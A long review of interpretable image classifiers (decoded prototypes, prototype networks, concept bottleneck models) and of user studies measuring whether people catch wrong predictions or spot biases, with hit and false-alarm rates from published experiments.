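The prototypes clearly help more than the labels alone on the digits, but the labels account for nearly all of the improvement on the coloured shapes. The result for driving scenes is weak even though Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images, and it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.15) that the doubling from 0.08 means little. The prototypes did reduce the merging of concepts there by more than half. Every concept also needs its own labelled example. When one concept in Kand-Logic had no label, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and with two unlabelled it fell to 0.42.

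*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit with a different training method. The baseline searched for digits that fit the sums, without any labelled examples, and classified 27% of the digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 96% with prototypes built from one labelled image per digit.

These prototypes have no decoder and produce no picture, but their labelled images connect a name with an appearance. A reconstruction cannot do this, because its error is the same whatever a slot is called. The swapping network's training pairs do not make the connection either, because they never name the shared colour. Adding one labelled image per concept would make it possible to check the names with little extra labelling, at least for simple images like these.

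### What the decoder fills in and leaves out

Even with the right name and a matching picture, a user does not know which features of the original produced the match. A developer could replace the decoder with one that draws softer edges or a different background without changing any concept prediction, so the picture cannot show what the encoder responded to.

The decoder fills in typical detail. If a stain covers the lower half of a triangle and the network still selects the triangle slot, the reconstruction shows a complete triangle, and the user may conclude that the network recognised the whole shape. The same would happen with the bird models that Saralajew and colleagues examined, which inferred features of the body from the head. A decoder attached to such a model would draw a typical body for the species, and the picture would look like evidence that the model had used the bird's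 actual body.

The decoder can also leave out the feature that mattered. The coloured-shape images have 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values. A white 2 × 2 pixel dot changes 12 values, about 0.1% of them. Suppose every triangle image has such a dot, this time in a randomly chosen corner. The encoder can learn to identify triangles from the dot alone. The decoder has no information about which corner the dot was in, so it minimises its error by drawing a dot at a quarter of the normal strength in all four. A user would probably mistake these faint marks for noise, if they were visible at all.

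### Matches that people would not make

Experiments on a related type of network confirm this worry. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with prototypes. It encodes the image as a grid of vectors and, for each prototype, keeps the similarity of the closest vector. ProtoPNet has no decoder, so the user sees a patch of a training image instead of a reconstruction. Near the end of training, the network replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, and this is the patch shown. *This Looks Like That* reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally share one meaning, such as the head of a black-footed albatross.

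Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that this kind of explanation works only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They found cases where the network rated patches as similar but a person would not, and cases of the reverse.

Noise too faint to see can be designed to make a prototype match the wrong place in a bird photograph. In one experiment, such noise made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach. The experiment targeted the five best-matching prototypes for each photograph and counted a success if the match moved for at least one of them. The noise succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to withstand such noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced their accuracy in naming species, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6%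 to 58.8%.

Noise like this has to be added deliberately, so the other experiment matters more for ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEGs, as might happen when a data set combines several sources, and trained three networks on the resulting data set. The networks correctly named 80–82% of the birds in test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% in the original test photographs. Compression had become a confounder, and people could not detect this from the patches because they can hardly tell a compressed patch from an uncompressed one. Once the cause is known, the repair is simple. Compressing training images at random gave 75–78% accuracy on both sets of test photographs.

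A decoder would probably not have exposed the compression either. Compression leaves fine traces that differ from image to image, and a decoder trained on squared error averages them away. A decoder might help more with the faint noise. If the noise made a swapping network choose the wrong shape slot, the decoder would draw the wrong shape, and the user would see the mistake.

Baniecki and Biecek showed that a classifier can work well with prototypes unrelated to its task. They replaced the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a newer network of the same family, with the most similar patches from photographs of cars. After some further training, the best version named 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for the same network with bird prototypes. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%. Some matches are almost plausible, such as a black wing with a black car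 door, but others are absurd. For one bird, the most important evidence was the similarity between its eye and a headlight.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design. Their results also fit a milder conclusion, that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. With enough similarity measurements, the final layer can tell birds apart whatever the patches show, even headlights. However, a user would discover this particular manipulation immediately on seeing the full photographs that the patches came from.

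Baniecki and Biecek's other attack, which assumes the attacker controls the training of a medical classifier, is harder to discover. They trained networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays to change the diagnosis whenever a small trigger appeared in a corner of the image. When they also trained the networks to keep the explanation nearly unchanged, the trigger changed 75–91% of the predictions, depending on the network and the type of image. When they let the explanation shift to other, misleading evidence, the trigger changed 78–97%. Inspecting the prototypes in advance does not reveal the trigger, because the images that illustrate them do not contain it. Medical images can also contain similar cues by accident, such as markings that happen to accompany a diagnosis.

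All these networks display real patches, so the figures do not apply directly to decoded pictures. Both designs share the underlying weakness, however, because the encoder measures similarity using features that the user cannot inspect. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that concept bottleneck models may be safer, since labels restrict what their concepts can mean, but they did not attack any of these models.

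### Making the prediction depend on the picture

Colamonaco and colleagues combined concept labels with prototypes in their Prototype-Grounded Concept Models, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. This is the main attempt so far to make the picture part of the prediction. The model first uses a segmentation network to cut the image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a portrait, and blacks out everything else. It then has three components:

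- The prototype selector encodes each image part as a vector, compares it with the vector of every prototype and converts the similarities into probabilities.
- The image decoder turns each prototype into a picture.
- The concept decoder gives each prototype a probability for every concept, such as 0.95 for "blond hair".

The model predicts a concept by averaging the prototypes' probabilities for that concept, weighted by how well each prototype matches. Suppose an image part matches one prototype with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the prototypes' probabilities for "blond hair" are 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. The result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which the model rounds to "yes". A separate network predicts the label from the rounded concepts.

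Training rewards correct labels, correct concepts and small reconstruction errors. Another loss term encourages the selector to try many prototypes instead of settling early on a few. One prototype can represent several concepts, such as blond, wavy hair with bangs, whereas each slot of a swapping network belongs to a single category.

The most important difference from the swapping network is a step that Colamonaco and colleagues call re-encoding. The image decoder turns the prototype vector e into a picture, and the encoder turns that picture back into a vector, e′ = f(g(e)), where g is the decoder and f the encoder. The model then uses e′ instead of e to predict concepts. Anything the decoder leaves out of the picture is also missing from e′. The predictions therefore depend on the picture, and replacing the decoder would change them, unlike in the swapping network.

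Decoded pictures can still be blurred or unrealistic, so halfway through training the model replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image. These image parts then stay fixed, and the model computes the prototype vectors from them. In the finished model, the user sees pieces of real images, as in ProtoPNet, but with a list of concepts beside each one.

Each row of the concept alignment table contains a prototype's picture and its concepts, so a person can check whether the concepts are visible in the picture. The table also defines each concept through its pictures. For example, an image part counts as "red" if it looks like one of the pictures whose row includes "red". In a model trained on coloured digits, the rows for "3" contain 3s in different colours and positions, which suggests that neither colour nor position affects the concept. If a prototype has the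 wrong concept name, the name won't match the picture in its row, and a person can find the error before the model processes any new images.

The added structure reduces accuracy only slightly. The table compares the model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model on coloured digits (ColorMNIST+), celebrity portraits (CelebA) and birds (CUB). The concept scores are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to images with and without the concept.

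| Data set | Concepts, prototype-grounded | Concepts, ordinary | Labels, prototype-grounded | Labels, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST+ | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | 78.5% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| CUB | 90.0% | 89.9% | 63.4% | 63.6% |

The bird result provides less evidence about pictures than the other two. Colamonaco and colleagues did not divide the birds into parts, and they trained the models on vectors from an existing network rather than the photographs. The reconstruction loss therefore applied to those vectors, and no decoder produced an image of a bird. A user could still look up the training photograph behind each prototype, but a photograph of a whole bird does not separate the wing from the background.

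Colamonaco and colleagues also tested whether the table helps repair a model. They corrupted the concept labels of the coloured digits, giving each 3 a 30% chance of being labelled "1" and each 4 a 30% chance of being labelled "8". Some prototypes then had a picture of one digit and the concept of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their concepts instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. One correction affects every image that matches the prototype, so this is much more efficient than correcting predictions one at a time.

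This is good evidence that the repair works once someone has found the wrong rows, but it doesn't show that people find them. Colamonaco and colleagues recruited no participants and illustrated the tables with example rows. A 3 labelled "1" is also very easy to spot. Other tables would be harder to check. The model for digits had 30 prototypes, while the one for portraits had 120 and the one for birds had 350. Judging whether a nose in a small cut-out is "pointy" is also harder than reading a digit. Using fewer prototypes would shorten the table, but in a test on scenes with simple objects, accuracy fell when the model had too few.

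Prototypes also allow a user's correction of one concept to affect predictions of others. If the user rejects "blond hair" for an image, the model can discard every prototype with that concept, which may change its other predictions. In simulated corrections on the bird images, where many concepts occur together, this worked better than changing one concept at a time, but it worked worse on the portraits. A mistaken correction would affect other predictions in the same way.

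The weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues identified remains after re-encoding. Re-encoding guarantees that a prototype contains only what is in its picture, but the picture may contain things that people cannot see, such as traces of compression. Similarity also still depends on the encoder. A row with a blond, wavy hairstyle does not show whether the match depends on the colour, the waves or the outline of the cut-out. Blacking out the rest of the image does rule out some confounders, since a background that the selector never receives cannot directly influence the match.

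In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine more directly which features matter. Their model predicts concepts from the code of an image generator. To examine a concept, they change the code step by step to strengthen or weaken the concept, generate a new picture at each step and mark the regions that change consistently across many steps. On skin lesions, the model's average F1 score for concepts was 63%, the same as the best competing method, which had learned from annotations of where each concept appears. On chest X-rays it scored 39%, the same as an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

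In the examples that Fang and colleagues show, the marked regions are smaller and more specific than those from other methods. They warn that a large change to the code can also alter related features, so they favour regions that already appear after small changes. A confounder that accompanies a concept in every training image would be especially hard to separate from it, because the generator has no examples of the two occurring separately.

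## Whether people catch wrong predictions

When the input shows a blue triangle and the decoder draws a green one, the user has enough evidence to reject the prediction. The user may still accept it because they look too briefly, trust the network, or mistake the difference for a flaw in the drawing. They may also reject a correct prediction because the drawing is crude. Nobody appears to have measured either mistake with decoded prototypes. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of pictures, mostly training images and parts of them.

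### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a person checks predictions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong predictions that the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct predictions that the person rejects. A perfect checker would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

Overall accuracy can hide both numbers. Suppose 10 of 100 predictions are wrong. A person who accepts everything is right about 90 of them and catches none of the errors. In general, if e is the share of predictions that are wrong, then

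accuracy = e × H + (1 − e) × (1 − F)

When e is small, accuracy depends almost entirely on F, so a checker can score well by accepting every prediction. The hit rate can also be misleading, since someone who rejects half of the predictions at random has a hit rate of 50%, but also a false-alarm rate of 50%. H − F is more informative because it is zero on average for anyone who decides without looking, whether they accept everything, reject everything or toss a coin.

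When errors are rare, most of the predictions that even a good checker rejects are correct. If 10 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, a person who rejects 90% of wrong predictions and 5% of correct ones will reject nine wrong predictions and about 50 correct ones. That may be acceptable if a rejection only leads to a second look, but less so if the person then has to enter every concept by hand.

Research on how people use AI advice has other names for misses and false alarms. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is therefore 100% minus the hit rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate. They argue that neither trust ratings nor agreement rates can replace these measures, because a person can trust an accurate system and agree with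 it constantly without being able to spot its errors. Their review found 22 studies with suitable measures. Interventions meant to help people rely on AI appropriately had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six, so there is little reason to assume that adding a prototype reconstruction will help.

### Guessing the output and rating the explanation

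In many experiments with prototypes, people either guess what the model predicted or rate the explanation. These tasks don't measure whether people catch wrong predictions, because a person can guess well and rate the explanation highly without noticing any errors.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found that people could work out what a network had decided while disagreeing with most of the comparisons behind the decision. Participants saw the ten prototypes that best matched an image, with a confidence level and a class number for each, and guessed which class the model had chosen. For ProtoPNet, which compares image parts with patches of training images, they guessed correctly 96.0% of the time. In a separate task, participants judged whether each prototype resembled the image region that the network had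 matched with it. They found only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches similar, and none of the seven methods in the study scored above 43.0%.

The guessing score also depends heavily on the display. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed people the prototypes for a network's two most likely bird species, without the probabilities, and asked which species the network had predicted. With ProtoPNet's prototypes, people were right 51.5% of the time, which is about chance. The score in the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues was probably much higher largely because the display included class numbers and confidence levels, which nearly reveal the answer. When Ma and colleagues tested a version of the network that illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one, the score rose to 62.1%. Several examples make it easier to see whether a prototype stands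 for a colour or a shape, which would also help someone name the slots of a swapping network. Participants were asked only to guess the network's prediction, not to judge whether it was correct.

Recognising a class from its prototypes resembles naming a slot more than checking a prediction. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people the prototypes for ten everyday classes, chosen so that nobody would need expert knowledge. The participants named the class correctly 98% of the time for ProtoPNet, but only 55% of the time for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

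In *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), an image generator produces the prototypes, so the pictures are synthetic, like those of a decoder. In 73% of choices on everyday photographs, people preferred an explanation built from classes that the image strongly activated to one built from random classes. This is weak evidence about whether people can catch errors, because a wrongly predicted class usually competes much more closely with the correct one than a random class does. The rest of the study collected ratings and preferences.

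### Similar examples beside handwritten digits

Almost everyone can check the classification of a handwritten digit without help. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with 165 and 184 participants, on a network that reads digits from the MNIST collection. Each participant saw a series of digits with the network's classifications, some of them wrong. One group also saw the three labelled training images that the network treated as most similar to each digit, while the other group saw three unrelated labelled digits. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

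| | With similar examples | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classifications, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong classifications, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Correct classifications, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

Participants rated wrong classifications as slightly more correct when they saw the similar examples, and this difference was statistically significant in both experiments. The examples did not reliably change ratings of correct classifications. An earlier experiment from the same group found the same pattern, so it is probably real.

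The likely reason is that the examples make the error understandable. In one case, the network classified a 6 as a 0, and the similar training images were 0s that looked like 6s. Seeing them shows participants why the network made the mistake, and they may then judge the answer less harshly. Knowing the cause helps someone repairing the network, but it hinders someone whose job is to reject wrong answers.

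The effect is small, and all the average ratings for wrong classifications are far below the midpoint of 3. People recognised most of the errors in either case. Participants weren't asked to accept or reject the classifications, so the experiments give no hit rate. A shift from 1.62 to 1.82 might change almost no decisions, or it might change those about a few ambiguous digits.

Ford and colleagues also varied how many of the classifications were wrong. Participants rated the errors as more correct when they saw more of them. The average rating was 1.23 when 3% of the classifications were wrong, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. People may become more lenient as errors become more common, but the larger sets of errors may also have included more ambiguous digits, as participants in the 3% group saw only about one error among 30 digits. Trust in the network fell as errors became more common, but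 the similar examples had no measurable effect on it. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown that the examples changed how people judged the errors.

### When the examples change what people see

A person checks a prediction by comparing it with their own reading of the image. Similar examples could do more harm if they changed that reading, and one experiment suggests they can.

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict the output of a classifier that sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball". Each person saw three blocks of 20 photographs, and in each block the classifier had labeled 14 correctly and six incorrectly. For every photograph, participants first said whether they thought it was about baseball and then predicted the classifier's answer. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four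 photographs closest to the one they were judging in a map of the classifier's features.

These neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers. In the last block, the group that saw them predicted 14.3 of 20 answers correctly, against 12.8 for the group that didn't. Anyone who recognised every photograph and assumed that the classifier was always right would have scored 14, which makes the improvement less impressive.

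The neighbours also made people worse at classifying the photographs, which was the easy part of the task. Over the whole experiment, the group with neighbours classified 94.9% correctly, against 98.1% for the other group. The 94.9% understates the drop because it includes the first block, when neither group saw neighbours. The group that later saw them scored 98.9% in that block, 92.4% in the second and 93.4% in the third. For one photograph, only 56% of the people with neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those without.

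Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours changed how people perceived the photographs, but some participants may instead have mixed up the two questions and given the classifier's likely answer as their own. The effect was also larger than it would usually be, because Glasgow and colleagues deliberately picked many photographs with neighbours from the other class. Still, classifiers tend to make errors on that kind of image. If a picture beside the original shifts people's judgement towards the network's answer, the hit rate falls on the images the network is most likely to get wrong.

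A simple precaution would be to have users name the shape and colour of the original before the reconstruction appears. This takes more time, and it is unclear what the reconstruction adds once the user has named the concepts.

### Prototypes beside birds

The most direct measurements of hits and false alarms come from studies in which people judged a network's predictions of bird species. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people one photograph at a time, along with the prototypes behind the network's prediction and the image regions those prototypes matched, and asked how confident they were that the prediction was right. They hid the species names so that people had to rely on the pictures rather than on what they knew about birds. Each study had 50 online crowdworkers.

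*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with two data sets, the birds and ImageNet, which contains mostly everyday photographs. Sixty people took part for each data set. The paper's method adds prototypes to an existing classifier without changing its predictions. It illustrates each feature that contributed to the decision with training images that strongly activate that feature. Participants said whether the prediction was right or wrong and whether they were fairly or only somewhat confident.

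Both papers give the share of correct predictions that people accepted, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus that figure. The table also includes InfoDisent, another prototype method, and two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, which mark the regions that mattered for the prediction.

| Explanation | Images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
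| ProtoPNet | Birds | 46.4% | 26.8% | 19.6 | Kim and colleagues |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 37.2% | 34.0% | 3.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 32.8% | 27.6% | 5.2 | Kim and colleagues |
| BagNet | Birds | 42.4% | 24.4% | 18.0 | Kim and colleagues |
| EPIC | Birds | 29.4% | 38.9% | −9.5 | Borycki and colleagues |
| InfoDisent | Birds | 42.7% | 19.3% | 23.4 | Borycki and colleagues |
| EPIC | ImageNet | 44.7% | 36.3% | 8.4 | Borycki and colleagues |
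| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 55.3% | 39.8% | 15.5 | Borycki and colleagues |

With every method except InfoDisent on ImageNet, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet's prototypes gave people some useful information, since they rejected wrong predictions more often than correct ones. With EPIC's prototypes on birds, people were more likely to reject a correct prediction than a wrong one. Perhaps the network tends to make mistakes when a bird closely resembles another species, so the wrong species' prototypes look convincing to someone who knows neither species.

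People who performed as they did in the ProtoPNet experiment would be a poor check on predictions in practice. If 10 of 100 predictions were wrong, they would catch about five of the errors and reject about 24 correct predictions. They would judge about 71 of the 100 correctly, while someone who accepted every prediction would judge 90 correctly. People who knew that errors were rare would probably reject fewer predictions, both wrong and correct.

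Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, meaning that people look for reasons to believe the prediction they are shown. The evidence for this is stronger for Grad-CAM, with which people accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions, than for ProtoPNet, with which they accepted 53.6%. Someone guessing at random would accept 50%.

To reduce this bias, Kim and colleagues also showed people four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and asked which was correct. When the network's own prediction was right, people picked it 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The ProtoPNet result shows again that its prototypes carry some information. They did not run this task for either prototype network on photographs that the network had got wrong. They did for Grad-CAM, and people's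 score fell from 71.2% on photographs the network had got right to 26.4% on those it had got wrong.

Participants liked the explanations more than these results justify. On average across all the studies, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5, after they learned their scores.

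Davoodi and colleagues criticise the design of these experiments. They argue that ratings on a fine scale are unreliable when people interpret the options differently, that the rectangles around the prototypes often cover more than the network matched, and that the display left out how much each prototype counted. These are fair points, and a better display might have raised the hit rates. It would probably not have solved the problem, since their own study used tighter outlines and participants still found most matches dissimilar.

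A larger gap is that neither paper included a group without explanations. Kim and colleagues had a good reason, because they hid the species names and such a group would have had nothing to judge. But without that group, the figures cannot show whether prototypes are better or worse than a plain prediction with a name.

### Generated pictures of concepts

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) did include such a group, and it used pictures of separate concepts. Its method is the closest of all these studies to the 2022 proposal. An entomologist suggested three concepts for telling apart five species of wild bee: fuzzy orange, fuzzy yellow with black stripes, and smooth shiny dark brown. An image generator drew pictures of each concept from a short description. For a new photograph, the method finds the generated pictures closest to it in the classifier's features. It then shows the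 user which concepts are present and which are absent, and can illustrate each one with a generated picture.

The participants had to name the bee species in ten photographs. The control group saw only the classifier's prediction, and the other group also saw the explanation. Two of the ten predictions were wrong. Chiaburu and colleagues chose errors for which the explanation supported the wrong species, so a user could notice the error only by seeing that the concepts did not fit the bee. Similarly, a user can notice a swapping network's error only by seeing that the reconstruction does not fit the input image.

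People given the explanations accepted 23.5% of the wrong predictions, and people without them accepted 29.3%. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people spot wrong predictions, but the samples are too small to support this. After they excluded people who got fewer than four photographs right, 34 people remained in the group with explanations and 41 in the control group. Each person judged two wrong predictions, so the percentages correspond to 16 of 68 and 24 of 82. The difference is just under 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be chance.

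The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, but its averages put an upper limit on them. People with explanations named 8.24 species correctly on average and followed the wrong prediction 0.47 times, which leaves 1.29 other mistakes. Even if all of these came from rejecting a correct prediction, the false-alarm rate would be about 16%. The same calculation gives at most 17% for the control group. So the explanations don't seem to have made people much more suspicious of correct predictions.

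The control group, which saw no explanations, rejected about 71% of the wrong predictions, a much better result than any in the bird studies. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since these participants knew the predicted species and had only five to choose from. But without a control group, a hit rate of 76.5% would have looked like a clear success for the explanations.

### From birds to coloured shapes

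None of these experiments used pictures that a decoder drew from a concept code, and the difference matters in several ways.

The most important factor is what the user already knows. Most people cannot tell one species of sparrow from another in a photograph, so they have to treat the prototypes as evidence for the prediction. If the prototypes look plausible, they have no other grounds for rejecting it. A user who checks a colour already knows the answer from the original image and only has to notice that the reconstruction differs. The low hit rates for birds are therefore probably a poor guide to how often people would miss the difference between a green triangle and a blue one. The digit experiments, in which people gave most errors very low ratings, are a better guide.

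The reconstruction should also make errors easier to see than a nearest example does. Suppose the network mistakes a 6 for a 0. A search for similar training images finds the 0s that most resemble the 6, which make the error look most reasonable. A decoder that receives the code for 0 draws something close to an average 0, which should be easier to tell apart from the 6. If the slots are cleanly separated, the reconstruction also changes only the concept that the network got wrong, whereas a similar photograph differs from the original in many irrelevant ways.

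Some experiments with similar examples have also had favourable results. Ford and colleagues mention a 33-person experiment with a tree-leaf classifier, in which some ways of displaying similar images made people's trust match the classifier's performance more closely. They also cite experiments in which explanations, including similar photographs, helped people estimate the fat content of food. None of these experiments used decoded prototypes.

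However, the features that make a reconstruction easy to check may also make it unnecessary. Someone who can see that a triangle is blue can reject the word "green" without a picture of a green triangle, while another picture of a bird does little for a person who can't recognise the species. A reconstruction is useful only when people can see a difference that the concept's name doesn't make obvious. This might be true of shades of colour or the shape of a nose, and it is certainly true of the unnamed slots in a newly trained swapping network.

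Crude decoded pictures may also mislead users, who have to learn which differences come only from the decoder's blurring and averaging. They can miss wrong predictions by ignoring too many differences, or reject correct ones by ignoring too few. The experiments with training images avoided this problem because real photographs don't have these flaws. Users may therefore reject correct predictions more often with decoded pictures than any of these studies suggest.

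The choice of participants also limits the results. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. A radiologist who checks bone spurs every day would have the expertise that the bird participants lacked, and might use a picture differently. But a professional who has accepted hundreds of correct predictions in a row may stop looking carefully, and a survey of ten or twenty images is too short to show this.

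The direct evidence gives little support to the idea that prototypes help people catch errors. The positive result for generated bee pictures is too uncertain to rely on, and the more reliable result for digits is slightly negative. The case for expecting reconstructions to do better than nearest examples is reasonable, but it rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

### The missing experiment

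The experiment that would settle the matter for simple images is not hard to design. It needs a swapping network, or another network with decoded concepts such as the one by Colamonaco and colleagues, and a set of predictions of which a known share is wrong. Participants would accept or reject the prediction for each concept, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of three displays:

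- the original image with the names of the predicted concepts
- the original image with the names and the reconstruction
- the original image with the names and a similar training image

The first display would show how well people do without an added picture. The third would show whether a decoded picture helps more than a real example. A fourth group would see slot numbers and reconstructions but no names, to test the case where the picture could help most.

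A study should include easy errors, such as blue for green, and hard ones, such as a pentagon for a circle, and report the hit rate for each separately. A single average could be high because people caught the colour errors, even if they missed nearly all the pentagons. At least some participants should also see long series with few errors, as they would in real use.

The main practical obstacle is the number of wrong predictions that people have to judge. A study needs about 300 judgments of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 70% to 80% at the usual significance level. It needs more if each person judges several. With two wrong predictions per person, as in the bee study, that means at least 150 people in each group.

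## Whether people detect unwanted model behaviour

A user could reject every wrong prediction without learning what the errors have in common. To find a systematic fault, such as a network that recognises triangles by their blue colour, the user has to compare many inputs, or look through the prototypes and notice something that shouldn't be there. Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly with explanations other than decoded prototypes. The results depend heavily on whether participants knew what to look for.

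### Finding a bias across many images

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used their own data set, Two4Two, which contains computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The position of one pair of legs distinguishes the animals. Peeky holds them inwards and Stretchy outwards. The animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour, can all vary separately, so the researchers could choose which of these features accompanied an animal in the training images.

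They added two biases. When the legs were in an in-between position, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the network classify animals that were ambiguous from their legs. When the legs clearly identified the animal, the blocks were mostly cubes on Peekies and mostly rounded on Stretchies, so block shape added no information. Background and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

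Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time to find out what the network had learned. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7% of the predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, the block shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%. Shape reversed only slightly more predictions than background, but changing it tended to shift the network's score in a consistent direction, while changing the background shifted it at random. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape mattered, and that background and posture did not.

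Each participant saw one of three explanations:

- an image grid, with 50 pictures sorted into five columns by the network's output, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other
- counterfactuals, which are rows of pictures in which one animal gradually changes until the network classifies it as the other
- five automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by pictures with the matching regions highlighted

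The grid was the baseline because it requires only the network's inputs and outputs. The counterfactuals are the closest to decoded prototypes because they come from the network's own code. The network was invertible, so every code z corresponds to exactly one picture. Sixt and colleagues moved z along w, the direction the network uses to separate the two animals, and converted z + αw back into a picture for several values of α.

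The main experiment had 240 participants, all with an academic degree and no experience with the data set. They watched three tutorial videos and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. The researchers excluded participants who had clearly misunderstood the task or copied their answers, and the table shows the results for the remaining 192.

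| Attribute | Correct answer | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they did help people find the colour bias, the more important of the two biases because the network relied on it more. With the grid, people did little better than chance at judging colour, and in a smaller, earlier experiment only 48.8% of 43 people got it right.

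Participants' written reasons help to explain this. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so they decided that colour was irrelevant after seeing a single blue Stretchy. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias, while those who considered what was "more likely" did better. For the same reason, many users would probably miss a confounder that accompanies a concept in 80% of the training images, whatever pictures they look at.

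The counterfactuals also caused false alarms. As an animal changed, its background changed colour slightly, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned this, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A user who steps through the colour slots of a swapping network could make the same mistake if the decoder also shifts the outline a little.

People who saw the concepts did worse than chance on every attribute. The highlighted region usually covered the whole animal, so it couldn't show whether colour, shape or posture mattered. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels in Stammer and colleagues' images, so highlighting would be a poor substitute for a reconstruction.

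The plain grid worked well, which suggests an easy addition to the 2022 proposal. Next to the decoded picture for a slot, an interface could show several dozen inputs that the network assigned to it, including borderline ones. These would keep the small details that vary from image to image, which the decoder's average loses.

### Learning a code by changing it

The user of a swapping network can change the code by hand and see what picture the decoder produces, whereas counterfactuals show people changes that someone else has chosen. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test. A decoder g produces a starting picture g(z) and a target picture g(z′) from two codes, z and z′. The participant sees both pictures but not the target's code, and adjusts a control for each entry of z until the pictures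 match closely enough. Someone who understands what each control does should manage this quickly.

Ross and colleagues ran the test on two data sets, one of simple white shapes and one of curves that combine a straight line with a wave. They compared three codes: a hand-built one with a separate control for each property, one learned by a variational autoencoder, and one learned by a plain autoencoder, which tends to mix the properties together. Fifteen online workers per data set used all three codes. On the shapes, they completed 75% of the tasks with the hand-built code, 51% with the variational autoencoder's and 15% with the plain autoencoder's. On the curves, they completed 83%, 63% and 34%.

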